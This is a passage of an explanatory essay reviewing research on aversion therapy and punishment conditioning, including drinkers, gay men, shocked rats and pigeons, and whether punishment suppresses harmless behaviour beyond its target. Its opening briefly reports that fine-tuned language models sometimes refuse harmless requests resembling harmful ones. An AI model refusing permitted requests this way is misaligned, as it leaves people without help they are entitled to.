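# Collateral suppression in aversive conditioning, and what it suggests about penalties in fine-tuning

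## What aversion therapy and punishment conditioning were

Aversion therapy is a treatment in which a clinician pairs something a patient does or wants with something unpleasant, usually nausea or an electric shock, in the hope that the patient will do it or want it less. Clinicians used it widely from the 1930s to the 1970s, mainly on heavy drinkers and gay men. In a related practice that began in the 1960s, staff shocked people with disabilities for injuring themselves. Most of the published work covers whether the treatment suppressed the target behaviour, and far less covers whether it suppressed other behaviours too. A man who gives up whisky because it now makes him feel sick may also give up ginger ale, or the pub where his friends are, or nothing else.

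The target behaviour is the act or desire that the clinician wants to reduce, and the aversive event is the unpleasant thing the clinician uses to reduce it. Collateral suppression is a fall, caused by the treatment, in harmless behaviour that the clinician was not trying to reduce. Clinical papers mostly call this a side effect, or "generalized suppression". The definition requires that the treatment caused the fall because people's habits change for many other reasons while they are in hospital.

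The same question now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers fine-tune them partly with penalties. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, and a penalty is a training signal that lowers the probability of an output. Models trained this way sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault that developers call over-refusal.

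### Two kinds of learning

Pavlovian conditioning, named after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, is learning that one event signals another, regardless of what the learner does. A child who has had a tooth drilled tenses at the whine of the drill on the next visit because pain followed that sound last time, and sitting still made no difference.

Punishment, in the technical sense, is an event that follows an act and makes that act less frequent. The term carries no moral meaning, and the event need not be painful. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a paper on applied behaviour analysis (the branch of psychology that changes behaviour by changing its consequences), gives the example of a driver who parks across two spaces and hears a passer-by call it inconsiderate. If the driver does it less from then on, the remark was a punishment. The driver's case differs from the child's in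 contingency, the degree to which the aversive event depends on the act rather than happening regardless of it.

Either kind of learning can reduce behaviour, so the two are easy to confuse. Blake (1966), in *An Evaluation of the Conditioned Aversion Method of Treating Alcoholism*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, describes an experiment that distinguishes them. In 1941 Estes and Skinner taught rats to press a bar for food, then sounded a tone for some minutes before a brief shock, making sure that no shock came straight after a press. The rats pressed much less during the tone and recovered after the shock, although pressing had never caused a shock. Psychologists use the term conditioned suppression for this general drop in reward-seeking while a signal for an aversive event is present.

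Most clinical procedures mixed Pavlovian conditioning with punishment. When a drinker took a sip and then felt a shock, the pairing of taste and shock was Pavlovian, and the shock was also a punishment because the sip produced it. Blake's patients could also end the shock by spitting the drink out, and he described his method as a blend of escape training and Pavlovian conditioning. In the theory set out in *An Evaluation of Aversion and LSD Therapy in the Treatment of Alcoholism* (Costello, 1969), alcohol first comes to arouse fear or nausea, and the patient then learns to turn away from it because turning away brings relief. Sometimes the contingency changed partway through treatment. *An Inclusive History of LGBTQ+ Aversion Therapy* (Davison, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) describes the treatment of gay men with slides and shocks, in which a patient could sometimes avoid the shock by moving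 the projector on, and at other times discovered that staff had disabled the button.

The mixture of punishment and Pavlovian learning matters a good deal for collateral suppression. A patient who has learned purely by punishment can avoid the shock by not drinking, and has no reason to give up anything else. But in Pavlovian learning, a patient associates the shock with whatever comes before it, including the treatment room and the therapist's voice, which precede it as reliably as the whisky does.

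### From Kantorovich to the present

Kantorovich, working in the Soviet Union, carried out the earliest shock treatment of drinkers in this literature. He paired the sight, smell and taste of alcohol with shock in 20 patients, and 70 per cent were abstinent at follow-ups of between three weeks and 20 months, while a control group soon went back to drinking. These figures come from *Atferdsterapeutiske behandlingsmetoder ved alkoholisme*, a Norwegian review of behavioural treatments by Johansen, Mossige and Eriksen (1977), which dates the work to 1930. Blake dates it to 1934, but a reading list from Athabasca University cites an entry for it in *Psychological Abstracts* for 1930, so the earlier date is more likely correct.

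*Post-Soviet Placebos* (Raikhel, 2009) reports that by 1933 Soviet doctors had moved from shock to emetics, drugs such as apomorphine that cause vomiting. Emetic treatment was recommended from the 1940s to the 1980s, and it was compulsory in the penal institutions that held drinkers. In the United States, the Shadel Sanatorium in Seattle ran the best-known emetic programme and reported on more than 4,000 patients over 13 years. A later review, *An appraisal of chemical aversion (emetic therapy) approaches to alcoholism treatment* (1991), counts over 35,000 patients in at least 75 settings worldwide.

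In the 1960s interest shifted from nausea towards electric shock, which therapists could time more exactly. Some treatments in the record were cruel. Sanderson, Campbell and Laverty, for example, injected drinkers with a drug that stopped their breathing for a minute or more, and a critic quoted by Blake complained that they had apparently not told all of their patients frankly what would happen.

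Therapists also used apomorphine, and increasingly shock, on people whose sexuality or gender expression they regarded as deviant. Diagnostic manuals of the time wrongly listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. In Britain the practice peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, and Davison and colleagues note that most patients were formally volunteers, though often under heavy pressure from families or courts. Women underwent it too, as *Lesbian and bisexual women's experiences of aversion therapy in England* documents. Dickinson, Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses and subordination*, interviewed fifteen nurses who had given these painful treatments, some of whom had thought their role was simply to follow orders.

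Contingent shock, used for self-injury from the 1960s, came closer to pure punishment. Staff gave the shock only when the person had just hit or bitten themselves.

Aversion therapy declined at different times for different groups of patients. Wahl (2025), in *The treatment of alcoholism that should not exist*, writes that drug treatment for drinkers peaked internationally in the 1950s and early 1960s and fell rapidly by the mid-1960s because the method was inhumane. Davison and colleagues date the decline for LGBTQ+ patients in Britain to after the mid-1970s and attribute it to poor results and the gay liberation movement. The two accounts are reasonably consistent if the use of shock was still growing while the use of emetics fell, though the Soviet Union departed far from the trend.

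Some of these practices survive. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts uses contingent electric shock, and three of its staff, Blenkush, O'Neill and O'Neill (2023), defended the practice in *Contingent Electric Skin Shock*. They point out that a task force of the behaviour analysts' association had supported it in select cases. The association nonetheless adopted the position that it is never appropriate. In St Petersburg in the early 2000s, Raikhel found that doctors gave drinkers injections or implants of disulfiram, a drug that makes alcohol dangerous to drink, but often secretly substituted vitamins or saline. That treatment descends from the emetic clinics but works through what patients expect a drink to do to them. There is no record of current aversion therapy for LGBTQ+ people in Britain, although other attempts to change sexuality or gender identity continue there.

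### How a harmless behaviour comes to be near a target

A harmless behaviour can be linked to a target behaviour by happening in the same place, involving similar cues, belonging to the same family of acts, or serving the same motive.

The plainest example of collateral suppression is avoidance of the place where the treatment happens. In a shock treatment for drinkers that Hsu published in 1965, only 24 of 40 men finished the first course. Blake suspected that the shocks went on so long that the men learned to avoid the whole setting more than the alcohol. The dropout figure is weak evidence by itself, since patients may leave a painful treatment simply to avoid being hurt, but only three of Blake's own 62 patients left after starting. Suppression can also be limited to the place where it was learned. *Lithium Aversion Treatments with Alcoholics* (Boland, 1974) cites work in which rats that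 learned through shock to avoid a flavour in the test chamber did not avoid it in their home cage. Rats that had become sick after the flavour avoided it there too.

According to Costello, the Shadel staff worried that patients might develop an aversion to soft drinks as well as gin, since both come cold from a bottle. The staff therefore handed out soft drinks freely between sessions to undo any such learning. This amounts to discrimination training, which mixes punished cases with similar unpunished ones so that the learner tells them apart.

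Hsu's procedure also punished only some of a family of similar acts. Patients had to drink six cups from a tray, one each of beer, wine, whisky, milk, water and fruit juice, and received a shock only after the alcoholic ones. All six required lifting a cup and swallowing. Blake objected that Hsu had never settled which part of this was supposed to become aversive, since swallowing a drink involves many things.

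A shared motive is harder to see than the other ties because the two behaviours need not look alike. Before shock treatment began, Blake taught 37 of his patients muscular relaxation as another way of coping with the tension that drinking relieves. Relaxing shares no taste or movement with drinking a whisky, yet it can relieve the same tension. If treatment weakened the wish for relief itself, relaxing should lose its appeal too. If it only stopped patients from drinking for relief, they should use relaxation more, so a shared motive would increase the related behaviour where the other ties might reduce it. A trial by Lanyon and others, which Johansen and colleagues summarise, offers some evidence for the second possibility but does not settle it. After nine months, 71 per cent of patients who had learned to stay calm in stressful situations as well as having aversion treatment were still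 abstinent, against 14 per cent of those who had aversion treatment alone.

In practice, the ties overlap. The fruit juice on Hsu's tray was in the same room as the whisky and in the same kind of cup, and patients drank it in the same way. If a patient later avoided juice, there would be at least three possible explanations.

### What it takes to show collateral suppression

To show that a treatment suppressed a harmless behaviour it did not target, an investigator needs measurements of how often the person did it before, during and after treatment, as well as a comparison condition. Many clinical reports included none of these.

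In Wilson's 1973 studies of shock treatment, alcoholics drank less while the shock conditions were in force and returned to their usual level as soon as the conditions ended. The return could be seen only because their usual level was known. Such baseline records are rare for harmless behaviour. Almost all the outcomes that Johansen and colleagues collect are rates of abstinence or controlled drinking, so a patient who stopped drinking but also stopped eating in restaurants would count as a success.

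Conclusions about side effects depend most on comparison groups. In the mid-1960s, Madill and others tested the breathing-paralysis treatment in a trial that both Blake and Costello describe. They randomly assigned 45 drinkers to three groups: one received the drug with alcohol, one the drug without alcohol, and one alcohol without the drug. Generalized avoidance, such as distress at pictures of drink or at television advertisements for it, was more common in both drug groups than in the group that had no drug. The treatment therefore did cause this avoidance, but pairing the drug with alcohol was not necessary, because patients who had never tasted alcohol while paralysed showed it too. General anxiety, however, rose in all three groups soon after treatment, including the one that never had the drug. An investigator who saw only treated patients would have attributed both the avoidance and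 the anxiety to conditioning.

The most informative comparison is with people who receive aversive events that don't depend on their behaviour. In 1970, Lovibond and Caddy gave 31 drinkers shocks only once their blood alcohol had passed a set level, and gave 13 others shocks at random. In the main group, 28 people finished, and 21 of them were drinking moderately at follow-up. Only five finished in the random group, which makes the comparison very small, and none of them had changed much. The others may have quit because they couldn't tell what brought on the shocks and came to avoid the clinic, or equally because they could see the treatment wasn't helping them.

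Patient selection can produce differences as large as any of these. *The Conditioned Aversion Treatment in Chronic Alcoholism*, a report from a single hospital, gives abstinence rates of 15 per cent among unselected patients and 55 per cent among those with a good social background.

### Four views

Behaviour analysts still disagree about how much harm punishment does beyond the behaviour it targets. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* lists side effects that the field has long attributed to punishment, such as escape, aggression and anxiety, but cites newer research that finds them less widespread than once believed.

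One view is that punishment suppresses behaviour in general, because it makes the learner afraid and fear reduces most of what the learner does. The opposing view is that it suppresses only the punished act, because learners work out what brings on the aversive event and otherwise behave as before. An intermediate view is that suppression spreads through similarity and shared cues, so harmless acts are suppressed in proportion to their likeness to the punished act. Psychologists call the curve that shows an effect weakening as the test case grows less like the trained one a generalization gradient. The sceptical view is that clinical treatment often conditioned very little, so the changes in patients, wanted and unwanted, mostly need some other explanation.

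The sceptics have considerable evidence in the case of drinkers. In a 1973 trial that Johansen and colleagues single out as well controlled, Marlatt compared escape, avoidance and punishment procedures with sham conditioning and with no treatment, and found no difference in total abstinence at three or fifteen months.

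## The view that punishment suppresses behaviour in general

William Estes, B. F. Skinner and Murray Sidman, American psychologists who worked largely with animals, made the best-known case that punishment suppresses much more than the act it follows, though not all behaviour. They claimed that an aversive event makes whatever comes before it frightening, and that a frightened animal or person seeks rewards less, including rewards that have nothing to do with the punished act. If they were right, a drinker who got shocks for sipping whisky would also have eaten and talked less in the treatment room.

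### Measuring fear by what a rat stops doing

Estes and Skinner published the central experiment in 1941 as "Some quantitative properties of anxiety". Their rats pressed a bar for food much less during a tone that came before an unavoidable shock. Skinner distrusted talk of anxiety as an inner cause, so they measured a change in behaviour. The tone had to last for minutes because a change in the rate of pressing takes time to show.

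Later researchers put a number on the effect. Kamin, in *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, describes a version in which hungry rats pressed for food for two hours a day. Four times in each session a noise or a light came on for three minutes and ended in a half-second shock. Kamin counted the presses in the period just before the signal (A) and those during it (B), and calculated a suppression ratio:

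suppression ratio = B / (A + B)

A rat that presses 40 times before the signal and 10 times during it scores 10/(40 + 10), or 0.2. A score of 0.5 means no suppression, since the rat pressed equally often in both periods, and 0 means complete suppression. Scores in between are slightly misleading because they aren't proportional to the rate of pressing. A rat pressing at a quarter of its usual rate scores 0.2, and one pressing at half its usual rate scores 0.33.

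After sixteen pairings of noise and shock, the median ratio among Kamin's rats was 0.02, or about one press during the noise for every 49 before it. Some of the suppression in such experiments is not learned, because the light slowed the rats slightly the first time it came on, before any shock had followed it. The learned part depends on how strong the shock is. Annau (1960), in a master's thesis at McMaster University, found that the weakest shock he used produced no conditioned suppression, while stronger shocks produced it faster and made it last longer.

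These results are good evidence for the general view because pressing was harmless. The rats gained no safety by stopping, and they lost food.

### How a room or a therapist comes to suppress behaviour

On this view, when a therapist shocks a patient for sipping a drink, the taste, the glass, the room and the therapist all come to signal the shock through Pavlovian conditioning. The next time the patient encounters any of them, he is afraid, even if he has not touched a drink. While the fear lasts, food, conversation and other rewards attract him less, and he does less to get them. When he leaves the clinic, the fear falls, and the relief teaches him to stay away.

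A person or place that arouses fear in this way can then act as a punishment too. Skinner argued in *Verbal Behavior* that the main effect of punishment is to turn the behaviour, or the circumstances around it, into a conditioned aversive stimulus, something that has become unpleasant because unpleasant events followed it. Suppose that a therapist who gives shocks walks over whenever a patient starts joking with his neighbour. The patient should then joke less, although nobody has ever shocked him for joking. As Sidman (1993) wrote in *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion*, "Anyone who uses shock becomes a shock." Skinner also thought that severe punishment of sexual behaviour could later interfere with sex in marriage, where nobody objected to it. The early stages of the act itself arouse the fear, so it can occur in any setting.

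The least obvious step is how fear reduces reward-seeking. Many researchers noted only that a frightened animal "freezes". Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, pointed out that this describes the behaviour without explaining it. He proposed that a learned act needs both a cue, such as the sight of the bar, and a boost from a drive, such as hunger. In his account, pain or the expectation of pain reduces the boost from drives such as hunger and thirst. The rat still associates the bar with food, but is less likely to press the bar when it sees it.

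In the simplest form of the theory, the chance that a rat responds on a given trial is p × (1 − a), where p is the chance without punishment and a is how strongly the rat expects shock, from 0 to 1. If p is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the chance is 0.3. When the expectation fades to 0, the chance returns to p. Nothing in the formula is specific to the act that brought the shock, so any other act that depends on hunger should also become less likely while the same frightening cues are present.

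The theory also limits how general the suppression can be, since fear should reduce reward-seeking but not acts that keep pain away. Estes cites experiments by Herrnstein and Sidman and by Waller and Waller in which a signal for shock slowed animals working for food and sped up animals working to avoid shock. By the same reasoning, a frightened patient might talk less to his friends and do more to please the staff.

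Not everything near a shock becomes equally frightening. Estes, drawing on work by Robert Rescorla, argued that when a signal reliably comes before each shock, suppression gradually narrows to the signal, because its end marks a return to safety. When shocks come without warning, fear attaches to many features of the place. Kamin's best-known result is consistent with this. Rats that had eight shocks, each after a light and a noise together, later stopped pressing almost completely for the light alone, with a ratio of 0.05. Rats that had already learned that the noise meant shock, and then had the same eight combined trials, had a ratio of 0.45 for the light. The light added no information about the shock, and they learned almost no fear of it. So a treatment room might arouse little fear if the taste of whisky predicted every shock, and much more if shocks came unpredictably.

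### Why Estes concluded that punishment acts indirectly

Skinner's doubts about punishment began with an experiment he reported in 1938. He taught rats to press a lever for food, then briefly had the lever slap their paws when they pressed it. Epstein (1985), in *The Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, recounts that the rats pressed less during this period but so much more afterwards that their total eventually came to about what it would have been without punishment. Harsher punishment might have had a different effect, since Solomon (1964), reviewing the field, stressed that the outcome of punishment depends heavily on its intensity.

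Estes repeated the work with electric shock and published it as a monograph in 1944. Shock reliably suppressed pressing, especially when it was stronger or lasted longer. For a while he suspected that punishment was the opposite of reward and weakened the punished act directly. He changed his mind because of what happened after the shocks stopped.

In one experiment he trained some rats for one hour and others for five, with food available every four minutes. He then stopped the food for all of them. For the first 40 minutes without food, he shocked one group from each length of training for every press and left a control group unshocked. Over the next four days, all the rats had an hour a day with the lever, with neither food nor shock. The control rats pressed less each day, as animals do when a reward has ended. The shocked rats began far lower and then recovered. Those with one hour of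 training caught up with the controls, and those with five hours overtook them. The five-hour result is weaker evidence than it looks because the controls had only one hour of training, so the five-hour rats might have pressed more than the controls even without shocks.

Estes reasoned that if punishment had simply sped up the loss of the habit, the shocked rats' response rate should have kept falling. He considered two other explanations for their recovery. Ending the shocks might have made the box feel more like it did in training, or the absence of shock might have seemed like an improvement. Both imply that rats should recover more after stronger shocks, but they recovered less.

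The remaining explanation was fear, which he tested in two ways. First, he gave rats shocks at times unrelated to what they were doing. Their pressing fell and recovered much as it did under punishment. Second, he punished two groups of rats for ten minutes, then put one group back in the box for two separate hours with the lever removed. These rats could not practise pressing or learn that it was now safe, but they could learn that the box no longer brought shock. When the lever returned, they recovered much faster than the rats that had stayed out of the box. A large part of the suppression must therefore have come from fear of the surroundings.

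Estes concluded that punishment suppresses an act indirectly, by making the animal afraid of cues that happen to accompany the act. The punished act is suppressed most only because the sight of the lever and the feel of moving it come closest to the shock. He at first struggled to explain why very severe punishment could delay recovery indefinitely, and suggested that the rats had also learned to withdraw from the lever. By 1967 he had a simpler explanation, that a rat that has stopped pressing does not find out that pressing is safe again. Nor does it find out that pressing no longer brings food, which could explain why some rats press more than the controls when they finally return to the lever.

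His experiments had a possible flaw, however. He began the shocks at the moment he stopped the food, so the rats could have learned that shock meant "no food now". On this reading, which Azrin and Holz proposed in 1966, they pressed more after the shocks ended because the sign of no food had gone, and fear had little to do with it. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, tested the idea with three groups of rats. Two groups first pressed for food while also receiving shocks, so for them shock had gone together with food. The third group had food alone. The researchers then removed the food for three further phases. Groups 1 and 3 received shocks only in the first of these phases, and group 2 only in the second:

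| Group | Food available | No food, phase 1 | No food, phase 2 | No food, phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |
| 2 | Shock | No shock | Shock | No shock |
| 3 | No shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |

They found some evidence that shock served as a sign of no food in group 3, the group treated most like Estes's rats. All the other changes in pressing seemed to come from the start or end of an unpleasant shock. Azrin and Holz were therefore partly right about the original experiment, but their explanation cannot account for recovery in general.

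Shahan and colleagues nevertheless reject a conclusion that many psychologists drew from Estes, that reward builds lasting habits whereas punishment only suppresses them temporarily. They argue that reward does not strengthen behaviour directly either, and Estes wrote in 1967 that he had been wrong to assume it did. Behaviour that depends on food also fades when the food stops, so the fact that suppression is temporary is weak evidence that it works through fear. The unrelated shocks and the hours in the box without a lever are much better evidence.

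### Sidman's list of harms

Sidman studied avoidance and punishment in the laboratory for many years before he turned to their use on people. He used "coercion" to mean controlling people by punishing or threatening them, or by letting them escape something unpleasant if they comply. He listed several kinds of harmful side effects and held that they could matter more than coercion's intended effect. Fontes and Shahan have since disputed his account of these side effects.

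Some of Sidman's examples are collateral suppression. Children whose teachers punish them for failing to learn may come to dislike lessons, teachers and school buildings, and as adults they may avoid further training. Sidman also cites the Code of Hammurabi, the ancient Babylonian laws, under which a physician whose patient lost an eye or an arm would lose the same. He reasons that many very ill patients must have gone untreated because no physician would take the risk. His example closest to the clinical record is that autistic children whose self-injury had stopped after aversive treatment too often went on living "as zombies". If treatment caused that, it was collateral suppression of the most general kind. But he gives no measurements from before and after treatment, and some of the children may have been just as withdrawn beforehand.

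Other harms on the list are not suppression. People who cannot escape coercion eventually fight back, and Sidman regarded the campaigns to restrict behaviour analysis by law as an example. Children of tyrannical parents become tyrants themselves. A therapist who gets a quick result from shock will use it again, whether or not anything else would have worked. And because punishment teaches no other way to get what the person wanted, even the target behaviour often comes back.

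Escape is harder to classify. Pupils drop out, workers leave bullying managers, and residents run away from institutions, which Sidman thought could be perfectly rational given how staff treated them. Coercion makes people leave more often, so leaving is not itself suppression, but it can cause some. A boy who drops out of school to get away from a teacher may also stop reading and seeing his friends. He may stop reading just because he is no longer around books, without having become afraid of them.

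Sidman accepted that staff sometimes have to use force to save a person from immediate self-injury, but he rejected basing a principle of treatment on such emergencies. His argument rests on laboratory work that he does not describe in the paper, and his examples from schools and families are extrapolations from that work.

Doughty, Doughty and colleagues (2007), in *Stimulus Control of Punishment Effects*, checked Sidman's claim that people who punish become punishers themselves. Of the 67 experiments they reviewed, only five clearly showed a signal for punishment suppressing behaviour before any punishment arrived, and none of the five involved humans. In seven others the punishment itself was the subjects' cue to stop, and the remaining 55 were ambiguous. The count is somewhat unfair to Sidman, because about 20 of the ambiguous experiments failed to qualify only because they had not ruled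 out Pavlovian fear, which is how Estes thought the effect came about. Even so, none of the 11 applied experiments gave a clear answer, so the idea that a therapist becomes a punisher is a reasonable inference from animals that nobody had clearly demonstrated in a clinic.

One of the five clear cases also counts against the general view. In 1956 Azrin trained pigeons to peck for food and then shocked some of their pecks while an orange light was on. They stopped pecking in the orange light and did not start again until several sessions after the shocks had ended. When the light was off, they pecked as much as before or slightly more. When Azrin instead gave shocks during the light regardless of whether the birds pecked, pecking fell only slightly. Fear of the light should have reduced pecking whether or not the shocks depended on it. Estes could reply that shocks for pecking make the birds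 afraid of pecking as well as of the light. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to give the animal a second, unpunished response in the same place, as in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, where rats pressed a punished lever less than an unpunished one.

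## The view that punishment suppresses only the punished act

Nathan Azrin and William Holz, American psychologists who worked largely with pigeons, set out the best-known version of this view in a chapter published in 1966. *Extinction and Punishment*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Idaho, gives their definition of punishment as "a reduction of the future probability of a specific response". The word "specific" is where they disagree with Estes. If shocks follow only pecking, a pigeon that can tell what causes them should stop pecking and otherwise behave as before.

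Some of the evidence comes from comparing shocks that depend on an act with shocks that don't. Church (1963) reviewed the early experiments and found more suppression when the aversive event depended on the response, although the results conflicted so much that he doubted whether punishment had any single reliable effect. The Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, summarises a 1965 pigeon experiment that shows the difference. Birds shocked for pecking stopped almost at once and recovered slowly, while birds shocked regardless of what they did kept pecking a little and recovered sooner. General fear cannot easily explain this, since the birds shocked for pecking could stop the shocks by not pecking and so had less to fear.

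Schuster and Rachlin complicated this view in 1968 with another pigeon experiment, which the Behaviorist Book Club describes. The birds pecked less only when pecking caused the shocks. But when they could choose between two situations, they chose the one with fewer shocks, whether or not pecking caused them. So a patient might keep all his harmless habits during treatment and still want to leave the clinic.

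The comparison doesn't show what happened to the bird's other behaviour, because it measures only pecking. Dunham (1971) argued for recording several responses at once, partly to test a popular theory that punished animals stop an act because they learn to do something else instead. After a decade of busy research, he found no direct evidence that this replacement behaviour developed. A later experiment, whose abstract appears on the Behaviorist Book Club site, recorded two acts. Rats that get food at fixed intervals often lick at a water spout between pellets, so the experimenters could punish either licking or lever pressing. Shocks for licking suppressed licking but left pressing largely unaffected, and shocks for pressing suppressed pressing but left licking unaffected. Both acts recovered when the shocks stopped.

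### Two rewarded acts, one of them punished

Licking and pressing are maintained by different rewards, so a more careful test uses two acts that earn the same reward. A rat learns to press two levers for food, and the experimenter then shocks it for pressing one of them. Fear of the box should reduce pressing on both levers, while learning that pressing one lever brings shock should reduce pressing only on that lever.

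Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rats each press both levers 60 times in a session before punishment begins:

| | Punished lever | Safe lever | Punished presses as a share of all presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rats before punishment | 60 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Rat A after punishment | 6 | 54 | 0.10 |
| Rat B after punishment | 6 | 12 | 0.33 |

Rat A has learned which lever brings shock, while Rat B has mostly become afraid. An experimenter who recorded only presses on the punished lever would think the two rats had learned the same thing.

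If fear reduces pressing on both levers by the same proportion, as in Estes's formula, the drop in safe presses gives a rough measure of fear. Rat B pressed the safe lever a fifth as often as before, so fear alone would have cut its punished presses from 60 to 12, and learning about the punished lever cut them from 12 to 6. For Rat A, fear accounts for the drop from 60 to 54 and learning for the much larger drop from 54 to 6.

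The share in the last column can hide a drop in pressing on both levers. A third rat that pressed each lever six times would score 0.50, as it did before punishment, even though it pressed nine-tenths less. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* therefore also compares the rate on each lever with that lever's earlier rate.

The design has two weaknesses. First, a rat may avoid the punished lever because it fears that object in that corner, without having learned anything about pressing. Experimenters can rule this out by using a single lever and punishing presses but not lifts, or pushes to the left but not to the right. The second problem is harder to remove. A rat that gives up one lever has more time for the other, so Rat A's 54 safe presses might be 40 that it made despite its fear plus 14 that it made only because it had spare time. A steady rate on the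 safe lever shows that the rat lost little harmless behaviour overall, but it doesn't prove the rat was unafraid.

In a 1966 experiment that the Behaviorist Book Club summarises, hospital patients could earn money in two ways, one of which also produced a loud noise. All of them switched to the quiet one. When the experimenters later arranged for the noise to come just before extra money, the noise began to sustain responding instead of suppressing it. An unpleasant event may therefore suppress or sustain an act, depending on what it has come to signal.

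### Why fear fades when the shocks depend on one act

Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, explain how the same shocks can produce either pattern. When a rat is shocked for pressing a lever, it can attribute the shock to the press or to its surroundings, such as the box, the lever and the sound of the lever sliding in. It learns mostly about whichever predicts the shock better. In one test, experimenters put a tone between the press and the shock. The tone predicted the shock better than the press did, and the rats were slower to stop pressing.

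One measure of how well a press predicts shock is the probability of shock when the rat presses minus the probability when it doesn't. If half of all presses bring shock and shock never comes otherwise, the difference is 0.5. If shock is equally likely whether or not the rat presses, the difference is 0 and the rat can learn only that the box is dangerous.

Early in training, the rat has had little chance to learn that shock comes from pressing the lever and not from merely being near it. It has been shocked in this box, near this lever, and fear of both reduces everything it does for food. As it presses less, it spends more time near the lever without being shocked, and the fear fades. Its knowledge that pressing brings shock lasts longer because, as Estes noted, it seldom presses and so seldom finds out whether shock still follows. On this account, broad suppression is an early stage of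 learning, and an experimenter who measured side effects only in the first session would overestimate them.

Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and his co-authors have several reasons to think that punishment and fear are separate kinds of learning. Frightened rats freeze, whereas rats that have learned that pressing brings shock more often begin a press and break it off. Kamin found that one signal for shock prevents learning about a second. A related finding is that this happens between two signals that shock is coming, and between two signals that presses are now punished, but not between signals of different types. Sedatives such as the benzodiazepines restore punished pressing at doses that don't affect unpunished pressing. These drugs relieve anxiety, which might support Estes's view, but they also help animals learn to act to avoid shock, which would be odd if they worked by making shock matter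 less.

The theory explains why a weak or unclear contingency favours broad suppression. If a rat presses 60 times a minute and every tenth press brings a shock, it gets six shocks a minute. Cutting its pressing to six times a minute reduces that to about one shock every two minutes. If the experimenter instead shocks the first press after each minute has passed, the rat gets roughly one shock a minute at either rate, so the link between pressing and shock is hard to notice. The box, however, still predicts danger as well as ever. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues therefore recommend punishing after a fixed number of presses to isolate learning about the act, though even then some fear appears at first.

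### Learners who did not find out which act was punished

In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (2019), members of the same group tested these ideas on 48 rats. The rats pressed two levers for food. Then, for six sessions, one lever produced a signal followed by shock. On average the rats pressed the punished lever less than the safe one from the first session, and the gap widened.

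The average combined two very different patterns. Fifteen rats largely stopped pressing the punished lever and kept pressing the safe one at close to their old rate. The other 33 modestly reduced their pressing on both. This second group stopped pressing during the signal for shock about as much as the first, and had pressed for food just as much before punishment began, so they were not fearless or unusually hungry. The difference was that they did not know which lever caused the shock. Two-thirds of the animals showed some collateral suppression and a poor response to the punishment itself, even though the researchers raised the shock more for them.

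The evidence on the safe lever is weaker than that summary suggests. Pressing there fell significantly in the 33 rats but not in the 15, and the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers found a clearer difference when they sorted the rats into three groups. Seventeen showed no fall on the safe lever, 27 showed a moderate one, and four, all female, showed a large one. At first those four stopped pressing both levers almost indiscriminately, and they clearly told the levers apart only from the fourth session. By the end they avoided the punished lever more than either of the other groups did. Their suppression went from broad to specific, as the theory predicts, but four rats are too few to support the theory strongly.

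In 2021, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues tested people with a computer game, described in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*. The 135 participants clicked on two planets, and half of the clicks on each earned 100 points. After six minutes, each click on one planet had a 20 per cent chance of bringing a pirate ship that took a fifth of the player's points, while the other planet brought only a harmless ship. Players could sometimes use 50 points to get a shield.

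A click on the dangerous planet earned 50 points on average. If the click could call a ship and there was no shield, the player also lost an average of 4 per cent of their total, so anyone with more than 1,250 points lost more than they gained. Still, only 43 people moved to the safe planet. The other 92 kept clicking both and gained no significant number of points while the pirates were present. They disliked the attacks as much as everyone else did and knew which ship carried them out, but had not worked out which planet brought that ship.

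Unlike the rats, these 92 people showed no broad suppression, and clicked about as much overall as those who had learned which act was punished. Losing points in a game is probably far less frightening than a shock to the feet, so a person who misses the contingency has little reason to stop everything. Failing to learn which act is punished thus seems to produce broad suppression only when the punishment is frightening. Otherwise, the learner may continue as before, including with the punished act.

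*A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, tested whether clearer contingencies help. In three experiments, 404 people played the game. Delaying the ship by up to three seconds after a click made no difference, but players avoided the dangerous planet more when 40 per cent of clicks brought a ship than when 10 per cent did. Players also lost fewer points overall when ships were rare, so the last experiment made the average loss equal by comparing a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent of points with a 40 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent. The frequent, mild attacks still worked better than the rare, severe ones.

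Before the final round, the researchers told the players which planet was to blame and checked that they had understood. Across the three experiments, 104 people had already learned this by playing, 191 changed their behaviour once they were told, and the remaining 109 largely did not change. Most drinkers in aversion therapy presumably knew what the shocks were for, so they were more like the players who had been told. They should therefore have had less trouble than rats in limiting their avoidance to alcohol, unless fear overrode what they knew.

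### When unpunished behaviour rises

Players who learned the game stopped clicking the dangerous planet and clicked the safe one more than before. Having time to spare could explain this increase, but a similar one happens even when there is no spare time. Brethower and Reynolds reported in 1962 that when shocks followed pigeons' pecks at a key of one colour, the pigeons pecked less at that key and more at a key of another colour, which came on at different times and never brought shock. Psychologists call this rise in unpunished responding punishment contrast.

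The Behaviorist Book Club reports that Lattal and others (1972) also found the effect in animals that were responding to postpone shocks rather than to get food. It also summarises an experiment in which Crosbie and others (1997) gave pigeons and adult humans two tasks in turn and punished responses in one of them with shocks or losses of money. Responding in the unpunished task usually increased. It sometimes decreased, as the general view predicts, but only briefly and only when clear signals marked the two tasks.

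Estes and Skinner's account does not easily explain contrast, because fear can reduce harmless reward-seeking but does not explain why it would rise above its old level. Contrast should also worry clinicians, because the response that rose in the pigeon experiments was the punished act itself, performed under a different light. If drinkers behaved the same way, shocks for drinking in a clinic could increase drinking at home.

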